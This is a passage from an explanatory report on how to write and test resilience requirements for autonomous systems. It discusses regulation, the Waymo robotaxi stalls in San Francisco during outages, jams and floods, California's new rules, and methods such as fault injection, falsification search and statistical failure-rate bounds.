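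The last condition limits the method. The pilots' results for blur don't apply to a strand of net across the lens, because that isn't a blur. The engineer's list of effects on the image is shorter than the list of causes it replaced and covers more disturbances, but it can still leave some out.

A requirement based on what human pilots can see can also be too weak. In silt so thick that the pilots see nothing, the requirement does not apply, even if the vehicle's sonar could easily find the pipe. In a hazardous place, the operator might need the vehicle to do better than people can.

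In a Consumer Reports survey, 59% of US adults strongly supported a "vision test" to show that automated vehicles detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver would, and another 20% somewhat supported it. Under the EU's parking rules, the manufacturer instead specifies the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, so the test object depends on the system's own ability. If a competent driver would notice a crawling toddler and the system wouldn't, a test based on human performance would reveal the difference, but a test with the manufacturer's own object might not. The rules do set a stricter requirement, forbidding collisions with any road user in the car's path, but the test may not check it.

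### Processes for finding and fixing surprises

The UN rules rely less on any of these yardsticks than on what the manufacturer does. The drafts, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), depend more on three things than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria:

- a safety management system, which governs how the company handles safety from design to the end of service;
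- a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use;
- monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are on the road.

The rules also contain requirements on driving, but these are qualitative. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, quotes one from the draft global regulation, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements.

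China has its own national standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that, at the January 2026 review of the UN drafts, China's representative described a corresponding national regulation that builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions.

Process duties have an advantage over thresholds because they apply even to events that nobody imagined when the rules were written. Suppose cars begin to stop in front of a new type of reflective jacket. No requirement mentions jackets, but a manufacturer that monitors its fleet will see the stops and must investigate them, and it can then correct the software in every car. The EU regulation similarly requires manufacturers to have processes for managing safety as new traffic scenarios appear.

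Monitoring can detect problems before a crash. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on *safety performance indicators*, some of which measure precursors such as near misses. GlobalAutoRegs' summary gives results for a set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, which means it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The time left before a collision at current speeds scored 0.832. Neither measure depends on why the vehicles got so close, so both can reveal a problem with an unknown cause. They would not reveal a problem that gives no such warning, such as a car stopping smoothly on a railway line.

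A process duty assumes that a surprise leaves a trace, that its first occurrence is mild enough to learn from, and that the company wants to look for it. Any of these assumptions can fail. For instance, if manufacturers don't have to report unsafe stopping places, regulators may never see the pattern.

The more basic objection is that compliance does not show that the system will cope. A manufacturer could have a complete safety case, trained staff and a well-run reporting system, and still sell a car that drives into an unfamiliar obstacle. Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become "a documentation exercise". The risk is larger in the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly acts after they are in use. The organisation wants reports to include whether the vehicle was outside its ODD, fell back to a stop or had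 remote help, along with the fleet's mileage. It points out that nobody can interpret the number of crashes without the mileage.

The UN rules allow authorities to examine the evidence and order more tests. But in September 2026 the UK pointed out mismatches between the requirements in Regulation 185 and the assessments it prescribes for authorities, including some requirements with no matching assessment. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but called them the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

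The choice is not all or nothing, because a process can have measurable limits of its own. For the underwater vehicle, an engineer could write (with illustrative figures):

> The supplier shall notify the operator of every unexplained fallback within 24 hours and identify its cause within 30 days. Until the supplier has corrected the cause, no vehicle of this type shall dive in the conditions in which the fallback occurred.

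The last sentence matters most because it protects the other vehicles during the investigation and gives the supplier a commercial reason to finish it, which a duty merely "to have a process" does not.

### Resilience without a number

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires resilience without setting a measurable limit or a detailed process. High-risk AI systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backups and fail-safe plans.

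The article specifies a system and a very broad adversity but omits the metric, target and timeframe from the pattern described earlier. As in RELAX, the words "as possible" set no threshold at which the buyer can reject the product. A supplier can argue that a second camera would have cost too much to count as possible. A court or a technical standard may eventually settle whether that argument holds.

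A demand to be "as resilient as possible" is still useful because it is broad. It would apply to a drifting net, which the underwater vehicle's silt requirement does not cover. Under it, a provider that ignored a cheap, well-known safeguard would struggle to defend itself, whatever caused the accident.

The article does not apply directly to road vehicles, which fall under the EU's vehicle approval law, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law. For other systems, the start date in the Act as passed was August 2026 for most high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

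### Getting better after each surprise

A process can run perfectly without improving the vehicle, so an engineer can require the improvement itself, which amounts to requiring antifragility. The requirement at the start of this section, that the vehicle shall recover faster when the same disturbance recurs, has several loopholes.

Requiring a vehicle to recover faster the second time favours vehicles that recover slowly at first. A vehicle that improves from 40 seconds to 20 passes, while one that recovers in four seconds both times fails. The improvement requirement should therefore not apply once a vehicle meets the five-second recovery rule.

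Learning about one disturbance can also make a vehicle worse at handling another. After an encounter with a net, the software might learn to cut its thrusters whenever it slows down, and then drift away in the next strong current. The wording has to protect what the vehicle could already do. With both repairs and illustrative deadlines, it becomes:

> Within 60 days of any unexplained loss of the pipe, the supplier shall reproduce the disturbance in a trial. The vehicle shall then recover within five seconds or half its original recovery time, whichever is longer. It shall also recover from every disturbance used in earlier trials at least as quickly as before.

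Requiring improvement after a surprise assumes that the supplier can reproduce the disturbance, which means that somebody has worked out what it was. Such improvement adds disturbances to the model one at a time and gives no assurance about the next one. A vehicle that has learned to handle nets, cables and kelp may well do better with a plastic sheet, but the requirement doesn't test that. If the supplier also varied the disturbance in each trial, with a heavier net or one on the other side of the frame, the buyer would at least know that the vehicle had learned more than a single case.

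Improvement is also hard to detect when surprises are rare. An operator with one vehicle may meet a particular surprise once in ten years, so its records will never show a trend. A manufacturer with thousands of cars sees far more surprises and can pass on the lesson from one car to all the others. It therefore makes more sense to require improvement from a fleet than from a single machine. UK law already provides an opportunity to check for this, since the transport secretary must assess the performance of the country's self-driving fleet every year. But the assessment covers consistency with the safety principles, which do not require the fleet to improve after each surprise.

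Every improvement also changes a product that somebody has already approved. The EU regulation allows software updates under controlled procedures, but an authority that examined the old software has less reason to trust the new version. Repeating the full assessment for each update would delay urgent corrections. In October 2026, the Netherlands suggested to a UN working group that makers of AI-based vehicle systems should run an audited "AI management system" so that each model update would not need a new approval. This would speed up corrections, but a faulty update would reach every car just as quickly. An engineer who requires improvement should also require that updates go to a few vehicles first and that the supplier can restore the previous version.

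## What did robotaxi failures in San Francisco show about such requirements?

One disturbance stopped many robotaxis at once on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. The cars, run by Waymo, stopped in junctions and traffic lanes, and some blocked emergency vehicles.

### The power cut of 20 December 2025

Waymo had foreseen dark traffic signals and designs its cars to treat them as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car sends a request to a remote assistant, a staff member who confirms over the network that it may proceed. The car waits for the answer. Waymo introduced this check as a precaution in its early days of service and says it worked well in smaller outages.

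The timeline comes from three records. Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the passenger service, describes what its fleet did. Smart Cities Dive reported the times given by the power company. The mayor's text messages come from a San Francisco Chronicle article, which Mass Transit also published as *CA* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark |
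| 1:09 pm | The power company dates the start of a "significant outage" to this minute |
| About 3 pm | The outage peaks; Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
| 5:46 pm | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
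| 8:24 pm | Waymo tells the mayor that all the locations he reported are clear |

The cars had therefore been crossing dark signals for about five hours before the requests piled up.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the area that had lost power. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, nearly two per car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that seems to be the number of stops. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

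More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but that percentage doesn't measure how long the stops lasted. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. According to SFCTA, at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and The Voice of San Francisco reports that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

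### Why a rule for one car failed for the fleet

Waymo had a workable procedure for one car at one dark traffic signal, but every car's check relied on the same group of remote assistants, and the outage made many cars need them at once. Waymo told the hearing that it had about 70 assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but would not give the ratio of assistants to cars. The US nuclear rule was based on a similar mistaken assumption, that a blackout would affect only one reactor unit at a site.

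A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how this goes wrong. Suppose five assistants are on duty and each request takes one of them a minute. During a blackout, each car sends a request after every ten minutes of driving. Each car is required to wait for confirmation when it is unsure, and a car tested alone gets its answer within a minute.

Five assistants can together answer five requests a minute, and 50 moving cars send that many. So no more than 50 cars can move at once, whatever the size of the fleet.

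| Cars in the blackout | Moving | Standing still | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 1 | 1 minute |
| 55 | 50 | 5 | 1 minute |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 10 minutes |
| 200 | 50 | 150 | 30 minutes |

If requests arrive evenly, no queue forms with up to 55 cars, and each additional car adds one more stationary car. Real requests come in bunches, so queues would start to form somewhat earlier. An operator that had seen only smaller outages would have had good results and little warning of this problem.

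The queue also builds quickly, with about 30 cars in the 100-car example standing still ten minutes after the blackout begins. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after its requests surged. Its staff told the hearing that the power company's estimates for restoring supply had been too optimistic, and that Waymo's protocol was to let passengers finish their trips.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, suggested another reason why delays might keep growing. He was partly speculating, but he had noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If the car at the head of a jam is fortieth in the queue for help, helping the 39 cars before it in the queue may free none of them. Smith argues that an operator will find this difficult to fix if it treats each car as independent. He also sees the jams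 as support for his proposal to set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition, so that pausing in a live traffic lane would not qualify.

### More staff or fewer requests

Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the blackout an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. In a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure. By contrast, William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that the jams could have cleared if the cars had been allowed to go without confirmation.

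In the 100-car example, doubling the staff to ten would work, and so would making the cars send requests about half as often. Waymo mainly chose to reduce requests. It now gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can mark a region as blacked out. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that cars in such a region don't need to contact an assistant at a dark signal.

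This should prevent the same jam, and it scales better than hiring. But it removes a check that Waymo once thought worth having, so the cars must handle dark junctions well enough on their own judgement. It also covers only blackouts, whereas Koopman wanted regulators to demand proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake, which might damage roads and cut the network as well as the power. The cars might then be unable to receive the region marking or help from the extra assistants. Koopman and Cummings both proposed additional permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. The table supports this proposal, since a fleet that is harmless at 55 cars can be a serious obstruction at 200.

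### A requirement for the fleet

In the pattern of Brtis and colleagues, the simplest correction is to the "system" slot. The system has to be the whole fleet together with its remote staff, phone lines and recovery crews. A requirement of that kind might read as follows (all figures are illustrative):

> When traffic signals fail across up to a third of the city, for up to twelve hours and with every car in service, the cars shall send no more requests per minute than the staff on duty can answer. Staff shall answer every request within 60 seconds. A car that has had no answer by then shall wait clear of the junction, where a fire engine can pass it. If a car blocks a lane, the operator shall remove it within ten minutes, without help from the emergency services. No car shall enter a junction unsafely to meet these limits.

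Checking the limit on requests would have revealed the problem on paper. To show compliance, somebody has to multiply the requests per car by the number of cars and compare the total with what the staff can handle. In the example, 100 cars whose requests are answered promptly would send about nine requests a minute to a team that can handle five.

The rate of requests per car is difficult to choose. On 20 December the surge came only after five hours, so a rate measured at lunchtime would have been far too low. An engineer would need to assume a rate close to the worst case, or design the fleet to withdraw cars automatically as the queue grows.

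The other limits cover what happens if that estimate is wrong. Moving a waiting car out of the junction keeps the street open, though it doesn't shorten the queue. In a solid jam the car may have nowhere to go, so the requirement also limits the time to clear the lane. The last sentence is there because the easiest way to send no requests is to drive on regardless.

### When moving is the greater danger

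The rule about stopping places requires a car to move while it is still unsure, which can be the wrong choice. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, tried to pull over after a collision in San Francisco. The manoeuvre was meant to reduce risk, but the car dragged a pedestrian with it. According to the Reuters report, regulators revoked Cruise's permit and the company eventually ceased operations.

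In the blackout, cars stood still when they should have moved. The Cruise car moved when it should have stood still. A requirement that only asks for a clear lane would have favoured the Cruise car's manoeuvre, so it needs an exception, for example:

> After any contact with a person, or with an object it cannot identify, a car shall stay where it is until somebody confirms that nobody is near or under it.

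On a normal day, this would occasionally block a lane and add very few requests. After an earthquake, hundreds of cars might detect impacts whose cause they couldn't identify, and all of them would wait for a person. The operator would have to include those requests in the fleet's total too.

### Flat batteries on 4 July 2026

Waymo's changes after the blackout dealt with dark signals, which played no part in the next big jam. On 4 July 2026, crowds leaving a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge filled the roads of the Presidio, the park beside the bridge, and unplanned road closures made the congestion worse. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) put the number of stranded Waymo cars in the dozens, while SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) put it at around a dozen. Some cars stood so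 long that their batteries ran out, and tow trucks had to take them away. Clearing the cars took several hours, according to Trock's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026).

This time the cars ran short of energy and road space. As an illustration, a stationary car that draws 3 kilowatts for its computers and heating uses 6 kilowatt-hours in a two-hour jam. If it arrives with 5 kilowatt-hours left, it runs out of charge and blocks the road before the traffic clears. The fleet requirement above wouldn't have covered this, because it contains no limit on energy. A further clause could require every car entering a crowded area to carry enough charge to wait for four hours and then drive out.

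The cars also blocked each other, as Smith had described. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that a line of Waymos sat behind a disabled one instead of going round it. Human drivers behind them took a while to realise that the whole line was stationary.

On the same night, at least two Waymos drove over lit fireworks, and one of them, which was empty, caught fire. This suggests that making the cars bolder would not be enough.

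### The floods of 18 November 2026

Unlike the blackout, the flood in November was forecast. Downtown San Francisco had 58.7 millimetres of rain on 18 November, the most for that date since 1918. According to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), Waymo said it had monitored the storm for hours beforehand, reduced the number of cars in service and stayed in touch with emergency agencies. It suspended service at around 11 am. Even so, the mayor counted at least five cars stuck on flooded streets. One passenger sat at a flooded junction for half an hour before remote staff moved the car to the right-hand lane.

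Cutting the fleet reduces the load on the assistants and the number of cars that can get stuck, but it doesn't change how the remaining cars behave when they meet deep water. Waymo had known about that weakness since at least May, when it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some drove into flooded roads in Texas. It updated the software, but a car in Atlanta later drove into a flooded street, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). A fleet-level limit therefore has to be combined with a requirement for each car, such as recognising water that is too deep and stopping before it.

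Five stuck cars are far fewer than the 63 retrievals of the previous December. The difference may reflect better preparation, a smaller fleet, or a different kind of disturbance. Infobae does not report how many cars were on the road.

Waymo went further before the next storm, pausing its Bay Area service at 4 am on 23 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). A parked fleet can't block a flooded street, so this is probably the right choice while residents have other ways to travel. But if a city came to depend on robotaxis, the required capability might include carrying people during the storm. Pausing service in advance also depends on a forecast, which isn't available for events such as a substation fire.

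### Four failures and no count of successes

All four cases are on record because something went wrong. Passengers and bystanders filmed the cars, the mayor sent texts, and officials held hearings. When a fleet gets through a local power cut without trouble, hardly anyone writes about it. Waymo mentions smaller outages in which its check worked, but doesn't say how many.

The 7,000 dark signals are the closest thing to a count of successes. Dividing the 1,593 stops by that number wouldn't give a failure rate, because an unknown share of the stops happened elsewhere. Nobody counted how many human drivers blocked junctions that evening, either. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes can't replace that count, because it is weak evidence about blocked streets.

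These incidents can't show how often robotaxi fleets fail under stress, or whether they cope better or worse than the human drivers they replace. A fleet that handled 49 out of 50 disturbances well and one that handled half of them well could both produce these incidents. But a single failure can disprove a general claim, and the blackout showed that a check that works for each car doesn't necessarily work for all of them together.

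### What California now requires

In its January filing, Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules, but California's regulators and legislators have added several anyway. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) updated its regulations on 28 April 2026. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls this the most significant update since the department first allowed driverless cars in 2018.

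Two of the new duties set time limits, and both have applied since 1 July 2026, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). A human operator must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. When officials mark an area as closed, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

The 30-second limit, a great improvement on 53 minutes, covers calls from officials such as firefighters. The jam grew out of requests from cars, and a company could answer every official promptly while its cars waited half an hour. The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, so in a jam like the one on 4 July, the cars could receive the instruction in time and still be unable to leave.

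A state law, SB 1246, deals more directly with the fleet. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), companies must maintain enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. In a fleetwide failure, they must immediately tell local authorities the location and condition of their cars. They must also send technicians to cars that nobody can recover remotely.

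The capacity rule comes closest to the limit on requests suggested above, but its effect will depend on how regulators interpret it. Communications capacity alone wouldn't have prevented the December jam, since a company can be able to carry 800 simultaneous calls but have only 70 people to answer them. The maximum also needs to be tied to a specific scenario, because calls peak much higher during a blackout than on an ordinary day.

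An earlier version of the bill required a fixed ratio of one remote worker for every three cars. Amendments in an analysis by the California Legislature changed this to one for every five, but the digest of the final law doesn't include a ratio. In the 100-car example, one for every five would mean 20 assistants, which is ample for the blackout. On an ordinary day with one request per car per hour, about 18 of them would be idle. In April, the Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objected to "rigid, prescriptive rules" in place of performance standards. This objection seems right, at least about the ratio. A limit on waiting time would protect the streets equally well and let the company choose whether to add staff or reduce requests.

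The same amendments would have required technicians to reach an incident within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time. The final law instead requires companies to dispatch them immediately and gives the DMV until 1 July 2028 to publish guidelines on reasonable response times. Until it does, the clearest benchmark for clearing the road is the 30-minute threshold for penalties. A city can seek up to $10,000 per vehicle when a car blocks emergency work for longer than that. The 40-minute ambulance delay of December 2025 might have qualified.

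Regulators can also withdraw permission for part of a service, as they did the day before the November flood. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", and the company linked the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Regulators can do this without predicting what will go wrong, but the restriction comes after the incidents.

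SB 1246 should at least improve the records. Companies will have to give the DMV quarterly data on immobilised cars, obstructions, crashes and their response to fleetwide failures, and the DMV will publish summaries for each company. To calculate failure rates, the DMV would also need to know how many dark traffic signals, flooded junctions and crowds the cars got through without trouble.

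## How can a resilience requirement be tested?

Suppose the underwater vehicle's supplier provides a recording of one dive in which the vehicle found the pipe again after every silt cloud. A monitor can determine whether the vehicle met the five-second rule on that dive. The buyer also wants to know whether it would meet the rule in all the silt that the requirement describes, which testing can partly answer. However, a test built from that description cannot show whether the description matches the silt over the real pipeline.

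### Judging a single run

A *runtime monitor* is a program that uses the system's signals to check whether the requirement is met, either during the run or from a recording. For the five-second rule, it starts a clock whenever the pipe leaves the picture and records a violation if the clock passes five seconds. The recording must run long enough after each loss to cover the deadline and any minimum duration.

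Some requirements depend on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the vehicle may surface only when it would otherwise hit something. If it surfaces and no collision follows, the recording doesn't show whether it needed to surface. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same difficulty with software that makes a car brake. An assessor has to use a model to reconstruct the drive without the braking, so the verdict depends on that model.

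Other requirements limit a probability, so a single run can't show whether the system meets them. To test the monitor that estimates such probabilities for their rescue robot, Camilli and colleagues changed the true values partway through a simulation.

In one run, a probability jumped from 0.02 to 0.11 after 300 observations, which broke the requirement. When the monitor gave all past observations equal weight, it still hadn't detected the change 80 observations later. When it discounted old observations, it detected the change after 29. It needed 63 observations to detect a much smaller violation. When that small violation lasted only 25 observations, the monitor detected a change but never confirmed a violation. Over 100 runs per setting, discounting old observations cut the robot's median detection delay by 94% to 99%.

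If each silt cloud counts as one observation and the system encounters 12 clouds per dive, 63 observations take more than five dives. A slight problem that lasted for two dives could end before it was confirmed.

### Causing the trouble on purpose

Faults may take a long time to occur on their own, so testers can cause them deliberately, a method called *fault injection*. The tester runs the system without a fault, runs it again with a chosen fault at a chosen moment, and compares the two recordings. *FaultGene* (2026) does this for driving software running on real computing hardware in a simulated world. It delays sensor readings, shifts the recorded positions of the sensors so that they seem misaligned, and flips single bits inside the processors to see how far the error spreads.

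Timing can change the result of such tests. In *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), a delay in the accelerator-pedal sensor did no harm for the first 120 seconds, but the engine speed deviated unacceptably between 175 and 375 seconds. The vehicle would therefore have passed a two-minute test. With two faults at once, the vehicle misbehaved from 170 to 300 seconds, except for a recovery between 190 and 230 seconds. It took 20 seconds to recover and stayed recovered for 40, so whether the recovery counts depends on the minimum duration in the requirement.

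Testers can also disturb the surroundings. In *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a robot that works alongside people runs until its performance is steady, and then the experimenters turn off the lights. If the robot hasn't recovered after twice the length of the steady period, they turn the lights back on. In *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a person pulled a door out of a humanoid robot's hand four times and then blocked the doorway. The robot still got through, in 65 seconds overall.

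Both experiments show that recovery is possible, but comparing two systems takes more care. *DiMuRe* (2026) introduces a set of tests that disturb a robot arm during a task, for example by tipping an object over. Each version of the robot's software faces the same scheduled disturbances, so a better score can't be the result of easier disturbances.

The choice of score also matters, because a success rate can hide differences in recovery effort. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) tested ten systems that control simulated household robots on 400 tasks. Two of them succeeded almost equally often, at 56.3% and 55.8%, but one needed 4.8 times as much extra work as the other to recover from disturbances.

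### Searching for a run that fails

Fault injection tests faults that a person has chosen. A computer can also search for a disturbance that breaks the requirement. The robustness value makes this search efficient because it measures how close a passing run came to failing. The computer describes a disturbance with a few numbers, simulates it, calculates the robustness value, and uses the result to choose the next disturbance. It stops when the value turns negative, which means that the system has violated the requirement.

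*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The input consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. With full throttle at the first three settings, none afterwards and no braking, the car peaked at 119.6 within the time limit, a robustness value of 0.42. With full throttle throughout, it reached 120.2, a value of −0.21. The first run's value showed that the car was close to the limit and that more throttle was worth trying, which a plain pass would not have shown.

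Random sampling never broke this requirement's speed limit in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each, because it hardly ever picks full throttle several times in a row. The best existing search tool needed 4.8 simulations on average. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues searched with a language model instead, and its first guess broke the limit in all ten attempts. The model could use the names of the inputs. A smaller model needed 25.2 simulations on average when the inputs were identified only by number, and 1.4 when the prompt called them throttle and brake and stated the requirement.

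Their method needed the fewest simulations, or tied for the fewest, on 14 of 21 requirements. But on two requirements about the car's gears, it found no violations in 100 simulations per attempt, although random sampling sometimes found them with a larger budget. Gears change in whole steps, so the robustness value stays flat and cannot guide the search. Failing to find a violation is therefore weak evidence that a system meets its requirement.

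Random sampling is even less productive in real surroundings. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, note that failures can be rarer than one in a million cases. They train a neural network to predict which starting conditions will cause a failure, test mostly those conditions, and use the results to correct the network. A fixed share of the tests still comes from natural conditions, so the search never completely excludes cases the network wrongly classifies as safe.

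A search can also find failures too unlikely to matter. *Adaptive stress testing*, which *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes for ships, looks for the most probable failure. An early use of the method looked for the most likely ways an aircraft collision-avoidance system could allow a mid-air collision. The method ranks failures by how likely each disturbance is, as estimated by experts or from data, so a wrong estimate can put a dangerous failure far down the ranking.

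### 11,160 simulated drone flights

In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) tested a system that controls search-and-rescue drones. They concentrated on moments when the drone changes mode, for example when a pilot takes over or the drone reaches the edge of its permitted area. Experts listed the hazards, and software generated tests by varying the command, its timing, the wind, the satellite positioning and the compass interference. The team compared these automated tests with ordinary development, then flew the failed tests on a real drone.

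The 11,160 simulated tests took 248 hours and produced 77 failing runs, covering 11 distinct cases. Three of these cases were caused by mistakes in the rules for judging a run, which didn't account for the autopilot treating two modes as the same. So even though judging a single run is the easiest part of testing, the verdict still needs checking. Of the eight real failures, seven involved changes of mode and one was a fault in the autopilot.

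In one of them, the drone ignored a pilot who tried to take control during take-off. Chambers and colleagues repeated the command 20 times at each of three delays. The drone ignored every command sent within the first second and 65% of those sent between one and five seconds, but obeyed all later ones. A tester who waited more than five seconds before taking over would therefore have missed the problem.

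The development team had found one of the eight failures during 18 months of continued work on the same software, with thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. This is good evidence that deliberately varying timing finds failures that ordinary testing misses, though the comparison covers only one system and the type of failure that the new tests were designed to find.

Chambers and colleagues then tried to reproduce six of the simulated failures on a real drone. Four happened again, and in one the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. The other two, which both involved the boundary of the permitted area, didn't happen again, and they attribute the difference to the simulator. They flew only tests that had failed in simulation, so the results don't show how often a drone passes in simulation but fails in the air, which is the more dangerous error.

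The 77 failing runs are 0.7% of the total, but that is not the drone's failure rate. The tests concentrated on awkward moments, which are much rarer in normal flying.

### What a run without failures proves

To estimate a failure rate, the tester has to draw disturbances as they occur in service. Suppose the vehicle fails to recover from a silt cloud with probability $p$, and each cloud is independent of the others. The chance that it passes $n$ clouds in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

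$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With an illustrative 12 clouds per dive, this gives:

| Clouds without a failure | Six-hour dives | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 22% |
| 300 | 25 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 250 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 2,500 | 0.01% |

Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clouds, or 15,000 hours underwater. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 clouds.

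The 95% means that a vehicle with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. This is different from a 95% probability that the vehicle is good enough, which would also depend on what the buyer knew beforehand. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) draws this distinction between classical and Bayesian claims for driverless cars.

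A perfect score in a small number of trials can be weak evidence of reliability. The humanoid robot opened a door by pushing in 11 out of 11 trials and by pulling in 12 out of 12, and the paper calls this reliable. By the formula, each result is compatible with a failure rate of more than one in five. The robot also did all the trials on the same laboratory door on the same night. The experimenters left out walking through the doorway because the walking control wasn't working well enough and a fall might have damaged the robot.

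For the simulated car, random sampling found no violation in up to 15,000 simulations, which puts the failure rate below about 1 in 5,000. That bound applies only to randomly chosen pedal settings, and a driver who holds the accelerator down breaks the limit every time.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose the vehicle's failures come from dirt that settles on the lens at the start of a dive and stays there. The 12 clouds in each dive then count as one trial, so 30,000 clouds provide only 2,500 trials, and the bound rises from 0.01% to 0.12%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure is directly followed by another.

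### Guarantees from sampled disturbances

The same kind of reasoning can support a guarantee about a computer-tuned controller. For a car that follows another car, Ait Si and colleagues drew random disturbances and searched for the controller that could tolerate the largest ones while meeting the requirement in every sample. They then calculated how likely a new disturbance drawn the same way would be to violate the requirement.

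| Disturbances sampled | Largest size tolerated | Upper bound on the chance of a violation (99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.039 | 85.1% |
| 100 | 0.0367 | 20.2% |
| 500 | 0.0305 | 4.6% |

The tolerated size shrinks because a larger sample contains harder cases. In the last row, only nine of the 500 disturbances affected the answer, and the optimiser would have chosen the same controller without the others. The bound depends on that count because an answer that depends on few cases is less likely to change when new ones are added. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% has less effect, increasing the bound only from 4.6% to 7.2%.

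If a finished controller had instead been tested on 500 fresh disturbances without a failure, the bound at 99% confidence would have been 0.9%, about a fifth as large. The difference arises because the same samples were used to tune the controller and to judge it.

This guarantee, too, covers only disturbances drawn in the same way as those in the test. Ait Si and colleagues drew them uniformly, so a push to the left was equally likely to be followed by a push to the left or to the right. For the underwater vehicle, ten random pushes would all go in the same direction in about one run out of 512. A steady current would push in the same direction every time, and in the earlier example steady pushes moved the vehicle furthest off its line.

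### Estimating the chance of something new

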